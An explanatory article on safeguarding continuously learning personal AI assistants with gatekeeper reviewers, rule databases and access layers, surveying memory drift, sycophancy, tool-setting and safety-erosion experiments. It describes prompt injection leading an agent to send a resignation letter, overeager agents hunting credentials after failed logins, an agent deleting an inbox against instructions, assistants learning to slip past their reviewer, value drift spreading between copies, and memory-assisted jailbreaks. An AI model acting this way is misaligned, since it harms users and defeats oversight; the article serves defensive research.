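# Keeping a continuously learning personal AI assistant safe: gatekeeper models, ethics databases and tamper-resistant access control

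## The assistant, the gatekeeper and the parts of the design

A personal AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that acts for one person through that person's accounts, files and devices. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Google DeepMind, 2024) defines an assistant by its function, which is to plan and carry out sequences of actions on the user's behalf and in line with the user's expectations. These actions separate an assistant from a chatbot. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an assistant that misreads an instruction may already have sent money from the user's account.

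Large companies brought such assistants to consumers in 2026. OpenAI calls its version dots, and Meta has a rival named Muse. Fried (2026) reported in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* that the user gives a dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone, and the dot then works in the background on its own cloud computer. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes chores such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and, with the user's approval, starting a refund request for a television that has since dropped in price.

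These assistants also keep learning after release, so the one a person uses in December may behave differently from the one its maker tested in June. This gradual move away from the tested behaviour is called drift. One group of proposals addresses it with a gatekeeper, a second model or program that allows or blocks each of the assistant's actions before it happens. The gatekeeper checks the action against an ethics database, which stores rules, principles or past judgments, and cryptography limits what the assistant can access without approval. The parts of this design come from separate proposals, experiments and products.

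### Two ways to learn after release

A model's weights are the numbers in its neural network. Training sets them, and they determine how the model responds to an input. An assistant can learn by changing its weights, or it can leave them unchanged and save text or data to a memory that it reads in later sessions. *Memento* (2025), a paper on agents that improve without retraining, makes the same distinction and notes that changing weights requires computing power and data, and that new training can wipe out old abilities.

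OpenClaw is an assistant that runs on its owner's computer and can connect to email and payment services. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the files that serve as its memory. One file holds facts and preferences learned from the owner, several others hold the assistant's character, values and operating rules, and a folder of "skills" holds small programs it can run. OpenClaw loads these files into the model's input at the start of every session, along with the owner's request. The assistant also rewrites the files as it works, so a sentence it saves on Monday can affect a payment on Thursday even though nobody at the company that trained the model has read it.

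It may seem odd that a model with unchanged weights can change its behaviour. *Memento-Skills* (2026) gives the mechanism as a formula, here slightly simplified in notation, for the probability that an assistant in situation *s*, with memory *M* at time *t*, takes action *a*:

$$\pi(a \mid s, M_t) = \sum_{c \in M_t} \mu(c \mid s, M_t)\; p(a \mid s, c)$$

Here μ is the chance that the assistant retrieves a particular stored case *c*, and *p* is the chance that the model takes action *a* given that case. Training fixed *p*, but μ depends on what the memory holds. As an invented example, suppose the memory contains two notes about old email. When the assistant retrieves "the user archives newsletters", the model deletes a message 5% of the time. When it retrieves "the user once deleted a whole year of mail", the model deletes a message 60% of the time. If the assistant retrieves the archiving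 note nine times in ten, the overall chance of deletion is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 10.5%. If later sessions shift retrieval so that the deletion note comes up seven times in ten, the chance rises to 43.5%, even though the model has not changed since its maker tested it.

Makers still have good reason to want this kind of learning. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent with frozen weights stored verdicts on its past work and later corrections. With Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a baseline that only searched a fixed set of documents.

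Learning by updating the model's weights requires a more complex system. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that trains a personal assistant from ordinary use. After each action, a separate judging model reads what comes next, typically the user's reply, and scores the action +1, −1 or 0 several times. The majority vote becomes the reward. When the reply contains a real correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also condenses it into a hint. The system then calculates how the hint would change the assistant's word-by-word probabilities and trains the weights in that direction. The updated weights take effect while the user keeps working. In simulations, the model matched each user's preferences after about 10.3 sessions, faster than memory-based methods. Real people give less clear feedback than simulated users, so it is uncertain how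 quickly the model would learn from them.

For safety, the important difference between external memory and weight updates is whether anyone can find and remove a bad lesson. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) favours external memory on this point because a person can open it, correct a single entry or restore an earlier version. A weight update spreads one experience across the network, which makes the lesson hard to trace or delete, and it can turn a passing complaint into a lasting habit. With external memory, though, an old entry can rank so low in search results that the assistant never retrieves it, and automatic summaries can overwrite earlier records. Either way of learning can change more than the assistant's skills because a new belief can change how an agent applies the values it already has, as Seth Herd argued in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes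 alignment* (2025).

### One action from request to record

A user whose assistant has access to their email, calendar and bank account might type "pay what I owe and clear out my inbox" and go to dinner. The instruction doesn't specify which debts to pay or whether "clear out" means archive or delete. People give each other instructions this vague every day. In *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) warned that more autonomy brings more accidents from unclear or misread instructions.

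The assistant reads the mail and finds an electricity bill. It writes a request to pay $84 to the electricity company from the checking account. No money has moved yet, because in the full design the assistant can only propose actions.

The request goes to the gatekeeper, which looks up the rules that apply. A sensible order is to check the action against rules that block, then against exceptions, then against what the user actually asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this order for the gatekeeper of the company's coding agent. For the bill, a blocking rule might stop payments to unfamiliar recipients, and an exception might allow small bills from a utility that already serves the user's address. The gatekeeper would then have to decide whether "pay what I owe" covers this bill. The rules can be ordinary text. OpenAI publishes a policy file containing the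 rules for its own coding agent's reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, they cover risks such as sending private data to untrusted destinations and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage.

If the gatekeeper approves, the access layer makes the payment. This layer holds the passwords and keys, so the assistant never needs them. Consumer products already contain parts of such a layer. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that dots can sign in to websites through a password manager, and that a feature called Wallet lets users complete purchases with their approval. A stricter access layer would require a signed approval stating the amount and the recipient, and would refuse to pay without one. Engineers call this "failing closed", which means that actions are blocked if the gatekeeper is missing or broken.

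A log then records the request, the decision and the result. *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) describes a simple version, the product's list of recent activity. If the assistant learns, a person can also use the log to compare this month's requests with those from the month of release.

A task can continue after a refusal. In OpenAI's procedure for its coding agent, the reviewer returns a decision and a reason, and after a denial the agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask.

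Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue against letting the assistant check itself, because training pushes the main agent towards finishing the task and an approval step becomes one more obstacle to get around. A separate reviewer has a narrower job, and its makers can test it on that job alone. Their illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI covers 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 needed no review because they stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off workspace where the agent can do little harm. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A personal assistant would probably send a much larger share of its actions to review, since paying, replying and deleting all have effects outside a sandbox.

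### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and all four could apply to the errand with the bills and the inbox.

The most awkward problem is overeagerness, where the assistant has the right goal but goes further towards it than the user would allow. For example, if the bank asks for a second password before it accepts the payment, the assistant might search the inbox, find the password in an old message and use it. Anthropic's staff have seen coding agents similarly search configuration files for other credentials after a login failed. Such behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like competent problem-solving and involves no hostile reasoning.

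The assistant makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. For example, it might empty a mail folder that the user shares with an accountant, assuming the folder belongs only to the user.

A real case from February 2026 resembles the second half of the errand. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails it would archive or delete, but to wait for her approval before acting. By her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, an automatic shortening of a session that has grown too long, and the shortened version no longer contained her instruction to wait. She sent several messages telling the agent to stop, without effect, and had to run to the computer. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound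 great*, wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete emails. The episode fits "honest mistake" only loosely, because the agent lost an instruction rather than misjudging a folder. It is still a good argument for a gatekeeper with its own storage, because a separate program that had stored the instruction to wait would still have had it after the compaction.

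Prompt injection is text planted in a web page, email or file that an AI system mistakes for instructions. An assistant that clears out an inbox has to read messages from strangers, any of which can contain such text. A fake invoice, for example, might include a hidden line telling the assistant to pay a new account. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained an automated attacker to find these weaknesses in its browser agent. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* recounts a demonstration in which the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI then trained the agent against attacks like this one. The Decoder reports that attacks can also arrive through calendar invitations, shared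 documents and any website the agent visits.

The last reason is misalignment, in which the assistant pursues a goal of its own. It might pay every bill correctly and then, while tidying the inbox, delete the bank's offer to cap automated payments. In its description of auto mode, Anthropic wrote that it did not see such misalignment in practice, though it tests for it in every model it releases.

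The gatekeeper blocks the action in each case, so it does not have to diagnose the cause. However, a written rule helps more with some causes than others. The rule "Never pay a new account without asking" stops payment of the forged invoice, however persuasive its text. No rule that short can settle whether "clear out" meant delete, so the gatekeeper has to interpret what the user wanted.

### Measuring the gatekeeper's mistakes

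A gatekeeper's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 actions in a month, of which 10 are dangerous and 990 harmless. The gatekeeper stops 8 of the dangerous ones and misses 2, a false-negative rate of 20%. It also blocks 99 harmless actions, a false-positive rate of 10%. The user sees 107 blocked actions, 99 of them harmless, and will soon want to turn the gatekeeper off. Looser rules might cut the harmless blocks to 10, about 1%, but let 4 dangerous actions through, doubling the false-negative rate to 40%. Blocking every action would reduce the false-negative rate to zero, but the assistant could then do nothing for the user.

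The share of requests that a gatekeeper denies differs from both of these rates. The reviewer at OpenAI issued 7 denials in 720 reviews, about 1%, but the snapshot does not include the number of dangerous requests among the 720, so we cannot tell how many the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues measured misses separately, on synthetic cases, because dangerous actions are too rare in the company's normal traffic. The reviewer caught 90.3% of the overeager cases, a false-negative rate of 9.7%. Anyone who tests a gatekeeper faces the same scarcity. Anthropic's figure for real overeager actions, for instance, rests on 52 examples.

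### Three questions about any gatekeeper

Three questions help to judge whether a gatekeeper's error rates, as measured in testing, will still hold after the assistant has spent six months learning.

A gatekeeper that receives only a request to pay $84 to a certain account cannot tell a real bill from a forged one. If it also receives the email containing the bill and the assistant's reasons for paying, it has more evidence, but it is also exposed to the forger's text and any bad argument the assistant has produced.

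OpenClaw's operating rules are stored in files that the assistant itself rewrites. A gatekeeper that kept its rules in the same place would be no more trustworthy than the assistant. The user, the maker or a thief with the user's password may also be able to edit the rules or switch off the checks.

A gatekeeper with fixed weights and rules stays as its makers tested it, but the requests it receives change as the assistant learns, and some will be of a kind that no test included. A gatekeeper that learns alongside the assistant can keep up with the user's habits. If both learn from the same memory, though, one false note saying that the user always pays a certain contractor can mislead them both.

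## What memory and further training do to an assistant's behaviour

A saved note can change what an assistant does even when the note is true. Seth Herd argues this in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, starting with a human example. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian. The child may already have cared about animals but not known that they were killed for food.

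Herd then applies the point to AI. Suppose a company trains an assistant to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. While working, the assistant concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people, and it saves that conclusion. Its weights stay the same and it still aims to do people no harm, but it now extends that aim to those animals or AI systems. A personal assistant could make more ordinary mistakes. To take an invented example, one told to protect its user's savings might conclude that eating out is the main threat to them and start declining dinner invitations for the user.

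Most lessons do not shift an assistant's goals. One of Herd's examples is learning which folder a certain kind of report belongs in. But an assistant learns both kinds of lesson in the same way, and Herd expects it to be difficult to block the ones that shift goals while keeping the useful ones. The evidence from real models in 2025 was anecdotal. Some chatbots had claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, possibly with help from ChatGPT's memory feature, and long conversations between several models had reportedly drifted into plotting a revolution. Herd called for proper experiments. The 2026 experiments described below measured narrower things than values, such as flattery and the settings of software tools.

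### How an assistant's values could change

The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three routes by which an assistant's goals could change after release. It relies more on arguments than on experiments.

An assistant's work can change its behaviour. A company can choose the training examples before release and remove tasks that reward bad behaviour, but an assistant that keeps learning on the job learns from whatever the job rewards. The essay compares this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. It also cites an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. A personal assistant's reward is usually its user's satisfaction, so it might learn to tell the user what they like to hear. If it also learned from its gatekeeper's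 verdicts, it could learn what gets past the gatekeeper.

Another route is reflection. Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for the process by which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, a person might decide that their moral intuitions all come down to maximising welfare, and become a utilitarian. An assistant might begin to reflect in this way when its goals conflict, or when it meets a situation in which nobody has worked out what people want. Developers may encourage this. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models expresses the hope that Claude will come to endorse its core values after careful reflection. Memory lets such conclusions outlast the conversation. It is less clear whether an assistant that questions a subgoal would go on to question its main goals, and the essay notes that several researchers disagree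 with its view of reflection.

If many copies of an assistant read and write the same memory, or receive the same weight updates, a value that one copy acquires can also spread to all the others. The essay cites Alex Mallen's argument that dangerous values are more likely to spread this way, because an assistant that wants long-term influence has a reason to shape later copies, unlike one that only wants to keep an inbox tidy. A company can limit this spread by keeping each user's memory separate. However, an agent could also copy the text files that define its character and start a new agent from them, without stealing any weights.

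These routes are most dangerous when the changes have no limit and nobody can read them. The authors think it somewhat unlikely that companies will release such assistants to the public. They do expect open-source versions, though, and a large gap in ability could tempt companies to follow.

### Safety training no longer comes last

When a model stays as its maker released it, safety training and testing have the last word. Learning after release takes that advantage away.

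Memory and further training make an assistant harder to test. Automated tools can put a model through thousands of scenarios before release, but testing an assistant as it will be after six months of use would require six months of realistic memories in which one event leads to another. For example, a refund dispute in March might lead to a saved rule about that shop in April and a refused payment in June. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that testers can probably invent a memory of the right size but would struggle to reproduce such chains. Testers could instead test assistants at intervals during use, but this would be expensive. The paper expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests will be enough if the assistant learns through text and there are limits on how much it can change.

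Companies can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, but this protection weakens too, because an assistant can later learn the material from documents it reads. A malicious user could supply the material a piece at a time, so that no single piece triggers a filter.

### Six models with and without memory

*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how memory affects personal agents. It tested OpenClaw and three software frameworks that manage an agent's memory (A-Mem, Mem0 and MemOS), each with six language models, from the small Qwen-3-8B to GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

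Each test had two stages. The researchers first gave the agent some history to remember, and then sent a new request. The system searched the memory, put the closest matches into the model's input, and recorded the answer or action that followed. The search turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. It then scores each memory *m* against the request:

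$$S(q, v_m) = \frac{q \cdot v_m}{\|q\|\,\|v_m\|}$$

Here *q* is the request's vector and *v<sub>m</sub>* is the memory's. A high score means that the two texts are similar, not that the memory should affect the answer. If a user asks whether a supplement works, a memory that the user believes it works will score very high, but the assistant should set that belief aside to answer objectively.

This kind of failure, in which the model agrees with the user at the expense of the truth, is called sycophancy. Zhang and colleagues used 200 sycophancy test cases from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The cases pair users' stored beliefs with questions that call for a neutral answer. Another model graded each response. Without memory, the six models failed 19.3% of the cases on average. With memory, Zhang and colleagues report average failure rates of about 37.5% to 44.9%, depending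 on the memory system. Their model-by-model results give slightly different averages, from 39.8% to 45.1%.

The table shows failure rates with no memory and with OpenClaw's memory. The last two columns cover a separate test, in which the agent had to choose safe settings for a software tool.

| Model | Sycophancy, no memory | Sycophancy, OpenClaw | Tool settings, no memory | Tool settings, OpenClaw |
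|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 30.5% | 88.0% | 31.4% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.0% | 51.0% | 54.3% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 33.5% | 48.6% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.5% | 8.5% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 20.0% | 42.5% | 45.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.5% | 42.0% | 22.9% | 77.1% |

Memory made all six models worse on both tests, but by very different amounts. GPT-5.1's sycophancy rate more than tripled with memory, but was still lower than any other model's rate without it. All six models are older than today's leading ones, so current rates may differ.

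The rates are also a poor guide to everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues had searched for cases that make models fail. In their own tests of 18 models, the median sycophancy failure rate was 97.8%. They counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers failed, so that figure is not comparable with the rates in the table. Comparing the rates with and without memory is more informative than looking at either set alone.

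Memory also made it easier to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. In these tests, a user first stored harmless memories, for instance about wilderness survival, and later asked a harmful question on a related subject, such as how to start an uncontrolled fire. The models treated the history as a sign of good intentions. These attacks succeeded about 3% of the time without memory and about 20% with it.

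### How a love of speed changes a tool's settings

The tool test comes from *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which presents 105 cases in which an agent does a professional task while its memory holds facts about the user's private life. In one case, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to merge a large catalogue using a tool that can check the data in "comprehensive" or "quick" mode. Memories like this one led models to choose the quick mode, even though the way someone reads novels has no bearing on how carefully a catalogue should be checked.

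Other memories of impatience led agents to shorten timeouts, the periods a program waits before giving up. Memories of thrift led them to retry less often after an error, and memories of a relaxed attitude to risk led them to skip preparing a way to undo changes. The most awkward result for gatekeeper designers was that memories of a self-reliant user led agents to remove approval steps.

The researchers ran each case with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories of the trait. They then counted the share *r* of important settings that moved from their no-memory value to a worse one. Drift is the difference between the two memory conditions:

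$$\Delta = r_{\text{trait}} - r_{\text{neutral}}$$

Across eight models, memories of the trait worsened 38% to 83% of the important settings, while neutral memories worsened 5% to 12%. This was a deliberate worst case, because the researchers had revised each case over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Zhang and colleagues used the same 105 cases, so the tool columns in the table above have the same bias.

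Some of the drift came from shared vocabulary, such as the word "quick" appearing in both the memory and the tool's options. To remove this overlap, Dabas and colleagues replaced the memories with ones that showed the same trait in unrelated situations. 85% of the drift remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. Memory software can add to the problem by dropping the context when it saves a memory. For example, "hates queuing for coffee" might become "prefers speed", which reads like an instruction for every task.

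The researchers also compared Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity under an explicit order to favour a trait with its activity under the opposite order, and the difference gave them a direction. Memories of the trait shifted the activity in the same direction, although they contained no orders. When the researchers shifted the activity back, the model returned to the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. A fact about the user seems to have had the effect of a standing order. This is a small, measurable version of what Herd described, though the researchers examined only one model this way.

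Real tools have such settings too. A scan of 6,062 publicly listed tools flagged 608 as susceptible. The researchers tried to produce drift in copies of 50 flagged tools and succeeded with 42, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged tools. In one case, an agent made a project on the code-hosting service GitLab public when it should have been private, which would have exposed code subject to health-privacy law.

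A gatekeeper could easily miss this kind of error because the user asked for the catalogue merge, the assistant is allowed to use the tool, and "quick" is a valid option. A fixed rule requiring a comprehensive check for every large merge would catch it, but someone would have to know in advance that the setting matters.

### Why harmless training data can weaken safety

An assistant that learns by updating its weights can lose some of its safety training even if every new example is harmless. This risk applies to any design that depends on further training, including Gwern's proposal for an assistant trained to emulate one person.

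Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, explain the loss with two earlier findings. First, safety training uses far less data than the general training before it, and a model tends to revert towards its earlier behaviour when training resumes. Second, safe behaviour depends on the weights staying within a certain region, which has sharp edges. A large weight update can move the model outside that region, and its refusals collapse abruptly.

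The researchers suspected that some examples do more damage than others. For each example, training calculates a gradient, which shows how to change the weights so that the model's answer moves closer to the desired one. The size of the gradient for example *i* is

$$G_i = \|\nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i; \theta)\|$$

where *L* measures the model's error on question *x<sub>i</sub>* with desired answer *y<sub>i</sub>*, and *θ* stands for the weights. *G* is large when the model would have answered very differently. That often happens with innocent examples that want a one-word answer, because a safety-trained model tends to write at length.

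To test the idea, the researchers trained three small open models on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Their method drops examples with unusually high or low error, then trains on the fifth of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median. After each dataset, they measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

With ordinary training, harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 36.7% of the time on average. The rate was 31.1% with randomly chosen examples and 10.2% with selected ones, so most of the reduction came from how the examples were chosen. Selected examples also lowered the rate from 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.6% to 6.0% for Qwen3-4B. None of the three models became noticeably worse at the tasks.

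The method reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. In a related test, harmful requests to the original Qwen model succeeded only 2.1% of the time. The selection also increases the computation needed by 51%. There might be a further problem for a personal assistant, because a user's sharpest corrections come when the assistant has done something very different from what the user wanted. Those corrections may well have large gradients. If so, the method would discard the corrections the user cares about most.

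### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* favours memory in plain language, which should help a reader spot a saved conclusion like "some AI systems are people". It helps less with the failures researchers have measured, because most of the memories in those tests would have looked fine to a reader. For example, a note that the user likes to skim novels is harmless until the assistant has to merge a catalogue, so someone has to check the memory against the task.

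A filter can do this automatically. Zhang and colleagues built one called MemGate, a small neural network that sits between the memory search and the language model. For each pair of request and memory, it produces a list *g* of numbers between 0 and 1. These weaken the parts of the memory's vector that should not count, and the score becomes

$$S'(q, v_m) = \frac{q \cdot (v_m \odot g)}{\|q\|\,\|v_m \odot g\|}$$

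where ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. On OpenClaw with GPT-4o-mini, the filter cut the rate at which memories leaked into unrelated answers from 27.0% to 3.5%. Failures in tool settings fell only from 62.9% to 54.3%, although they fell much further with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sycophancy barely moved, from 33.5% to 31.5%. The researchers put this down partly to the model's own habit of agreeing. The user's belief is also relevant to the question, so a filter that looks for irrelevant memories has little reason to remove it.

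Pulipaka and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. When they had a language model choose which memories to use, sycophancy hardly changed. A strict similarity threshold cut it from 88% to 14%, but the assistants failed to make full use of helpful memories in 97% of the cases that called for them, up from 20%. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant memories is easier but less effective. In tool tests by Dabas and colleagues, such an instruction lowered GPT-5.4's rate of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, while the rate with neutral memories was 7%.

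Memories also change as the assistant rewrites them, and a fixed reference copy addresses this problem. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One summary turns this into "likes spicy food", a later one into "loves very spicy food", and the assistant ends up suggesting ghost pepper wings. The paper proposes keeping a permanent log of the original conversations, which the assistant can add to but never edit, alongside a working memory that it can rewrite. The system corrects the working memory against the log at regular intervals.

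If each rewrite adds an error of at most *ε*, the total could reach *Tε* after *T* rewrites, but a correction every *N* rewrites holds it to about *Nε*, plus any error the correction leaves behind. With an illustrative *ε* of 0.001, 500 rewrites could add up to an error of 0.5, while a correction every 20 rewrites would keep it near 0.02. This assumes that the corrections work, and Lam and colleagues did not test their design. Their design would also reject any new memory that contradicts protected facts, which could stop the assistant from learning that its user has moved house. The log would not stop the assistant from applying a true memory in the wrong place.

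A model's safety-trained weights can also serve as a reference copy. When Bach and colleagues penalised Qwen2.5-7B for moving away from that version, harmful requests still succeeded 33.5% of the time, against 36.7% without the penalty. Capping the size of each update lowered the rate only to 31.2%. Protecting the weights most important to earlier tasks lowered it to 17.4%, but barely helped Llama-3.1-8B. Keeping each task's changes separate from earlier ones worked better, with rates of 16.5% on Qwen and 23.3% on Llama. A limit on change therefore has to protect the weights that safety depends on, because capping the size of updates does little.

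The experiments provide only indirect evidence about asking users to approve what the assistant saves. Approval should catch plain errors, such as a note saying "loves very spicy food" about a user who likes mild food. But a user who hates waiting will probably approve a note that says so, and people with mistaken beliefs are unlikely to delete notes recording them. Most of the memories in the sycophancy and tool tests were of these kinds. Asking users when a memory is about to affect something important would probably help more, but it would interrupt them more often.

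Developers could also repeat the safety training. The essay on continual learning suggests doing a small amount each day before the updated assistant is used again. This might weaken the assistant's other abilities. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that two stages of safety training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of refusing harmful requests from 44.8 to 95.5, but lowered its score for following instructions from 64.3 to 51.9. Their method uses a few hundred general examples to find the directions in which changing the weights would harm other abilities, and removes those directions from each safety update. With this method, the model scored 97.1 for refusals and 64.0 for instructions. They did not test daily retraining, so small losses might still add up.

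### How continual learning might help alignment

The essay on continual learning also describes benefits. If an assistant keeps its memories in plain language, a monitor can inspect what it knows as well as what it does. Developers could also correct mistakes sooner. When an assistant mishandles a situation nobody foresaw, they could retrain it on that situation, which may be more reliable than adding another line to its instructions. The essay leaves open whether methods that teach skills well would teach values equally well.

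Memory could also help an assistant explain its own behaviour better. Models often lose their earlier reasoning once they have answered, so a later explanation may leave out something important. An honest assistant with a detailed memory could explain why it cancelled a payment months earlier.

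## Guardian Angels: an assistant trained to emulate one person

Most of the countermeasures described so far try to keep an assistant close to the version its maker tested. In *Guardian Angels*, the writer Gwern Branwen would let the weights keep changing, as long as the changes make the assistant more like its user. He proposes training a language model on everything the user has written until it shares that person's personality, values and preferences. The user would decide what is worth doing, and the "guardian angel" would do it, screen incoming messages and supervise other AI agents.

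Gwern's great-aunt partly inspired the idea. She no longer trusted herself to recognise scams, so her daughter screened all her calls. Gwern expects most people to need similar help against AI-written scams within a few years, but doesn't trust ordinary chatbots to provide it because their makers profit from advertising and subscriptions.

### Why a better prompt is not enough

Gwern thinks long prompts and saved notes will never teach an ordinary assistant enough about its user. A model can now read at most several books' worth of text at once, but a lifetime of email, reading and appointments is far longer. Searching saved notes helps only if the assistant knows what to look for. Gwern also argues that a model mostly uses a prompt to find an answer it learned in training, so no number of examples in the prompt will help if training never covered the problem.

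The evidence for this is mostly Gwern's own experience. He has published millions of words, yet found that GPT-5.5 Pro imitated his writing less well in 2026 than the much smaller GPT-3 had in 2020. He blames the later stage of training that turns a model into a polite assistant for everyone.

He also thinks corrections are wasted on a model with frozen weights. A user who spends an hour explaining a mistake has to store the lesson outside the model, where it takes up room in the prompt and may backfire. This seems too pessimistic, since stored corrections clearly helped the frozen agent in the Mistral Large experiment.

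The objection most relevant to safety is that a general assistant has to serve anyone. Some user somewhere has a good reason to email a list of passwords abroad, so the model doesn't treat such a request as absurd. If an attack of this kind works once on a model with frozen weights, the attacker can repeat it.

### Training on each new piece of text

Gwern would start with a model whose training had kept its range of styles and personalities, and train it on the user's archive of emails, chats and past sessions. After that, the assistant would learn by dynamic evaluation, a technique from the 2010s in which a model trains on text as the text arrives. When the user writes a new passage *x<sub>t</sub>*, the model first predicts it word by word from the preceding text *c<sub>t</sub>*. It then changes its weights *θ* so that it would have predicted the passage a little better:

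$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p(x_t \mid c_t; \theta_{t-1})$$

Here *η* sets the step size. Suppose the assistant asks what to do with old newsletters and the user replies "archive". If the model had given that reply a 10% chance, its error was −ln 0.10, or about 2.3. An update that raises the chance to 40% cuts the error to about 0.9. Unlike OpenClaw-RL, the method needs no judge to score the assistant's actions, because it trains the model to predict what the user says.

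Gwern thinks the problem of models losing old abilities during new training is largely solved. Large models have spare capacity, and mixing in a small amount of old data, perhaps adding 5% to the cost, preserves those abilities. Where the original data is unavailable, he suggests using public web text. That might preserve general knowledge, but ordinary web pages contain few examples of an assistant refusing a harmful request, so they would probably do little to preserve the refusals that wore away in the experiments by Bach and colleagues. Gwern may not mind, since he wants to get rid of the standard assistant personality anyway.

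Updating the model as it runs at least triples the computation required, because calculating the weight changes takes about twice as much computation as making the prediction. Gwern tells designers to budget more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices.

Everything the assistant learns from goes into an append-only log, so a developer can train a fresh copy at any time. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can remove a bad lesson from a network's weights. A developer could retrain without the entry that caused the problem, but would first have to identify it.

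### Asking the user and adding to the data

Daily life is repetitive, and a thousand emails confirming meetings are almost no help in predicting what someone would do if a friend asked for a large loan. Gwern therefore wants the assistant to use active learning, which means choosing the questions it will learn most from. One way is to train several versions of the model and ask the user about cases where the versions give different answers. Another is to use a prompt Gwern already uses for interviews, which has a model draft many questions, write several possible answers to each, and pick the most interesting question.

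The choice of questions can greatly affect how quickly an assistant learns its user's preferences. Suppose it has to find the largest payment, between $0 and $1,000, that its user would let it make alone. If it asks about $500 and then keeps halving the remaining range, ten answers narrow the limit to within about $1. Ten questions about random amounts would typically leave a range of around $180. Real preferences are more complicated than a single number, and a comment in the source file of Gwern's essay describes the essay's general claim about this speed-up as "hand-wavy".

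The essay also relies on theory about learners that can consult an expert. In a method known as DAgger, the learner acts, the expert says what it should have done in the situations it got into, and those answers join the training data. Theorists measure such a learner by its regret, the extra error it makes compared with the best fixed model of its kind:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta_t) - \min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta)$$

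Here *ℓ<sub>t</sub>* is the error on action *t*. If regret grows more slowly than the number of actions *T*, the learner's average error approaches that of the best model. Another comment in the file quotes a warning from Claude that such guarantees ensure only the best performance this type of model can achieve. They are of little use if no such model can represent the user well. The learner could also make one disastrous payment and still have a low average error.

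The last part of the method is to generate extra training data. Models that learn a fact in one phrasing often fail to use it in another. For instance, a model that learns "A is B" may be unable to say what B is. Gwern proposes having a model expand the user's texts before training by rephrasing them, turning them into questions and answers, and adding comments on what the user meant. If an old chat contained the line "fine, but never again with that airline", a comment might explain that the user had missed a connection. The comments are also used to build a written profile of the user, and a question counts as valuable if its answer changes that profile a lot.

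But the comments are the model's guesses. If it wrongly infers that the user objects to flying in general, further training could reinforce that mistake.

### Shared values as a source of safety

Gwern argues that an assistant with its user's values has no separate aims to pursue at the user's expense, so the user can trust it as much as they trust themselves. The assistant asks the user when it is unsure. Nobody has to settle what is good for everyone, and drift only has to be slow enough not to matter within one lifetime. Gwern thinks this approach could let an assistant act alone more than 99% of the time.

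Building the assistant for one person should also help against prompt injection, which can make the assistant a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that a stranger tricks into misusing its privileges. If a guardian angel's user has no dealings with Russia, an email telling it to send passwords there would not fit anything the user does. The guardian angel would read the email without obeying it, as a person does with a phishing message.

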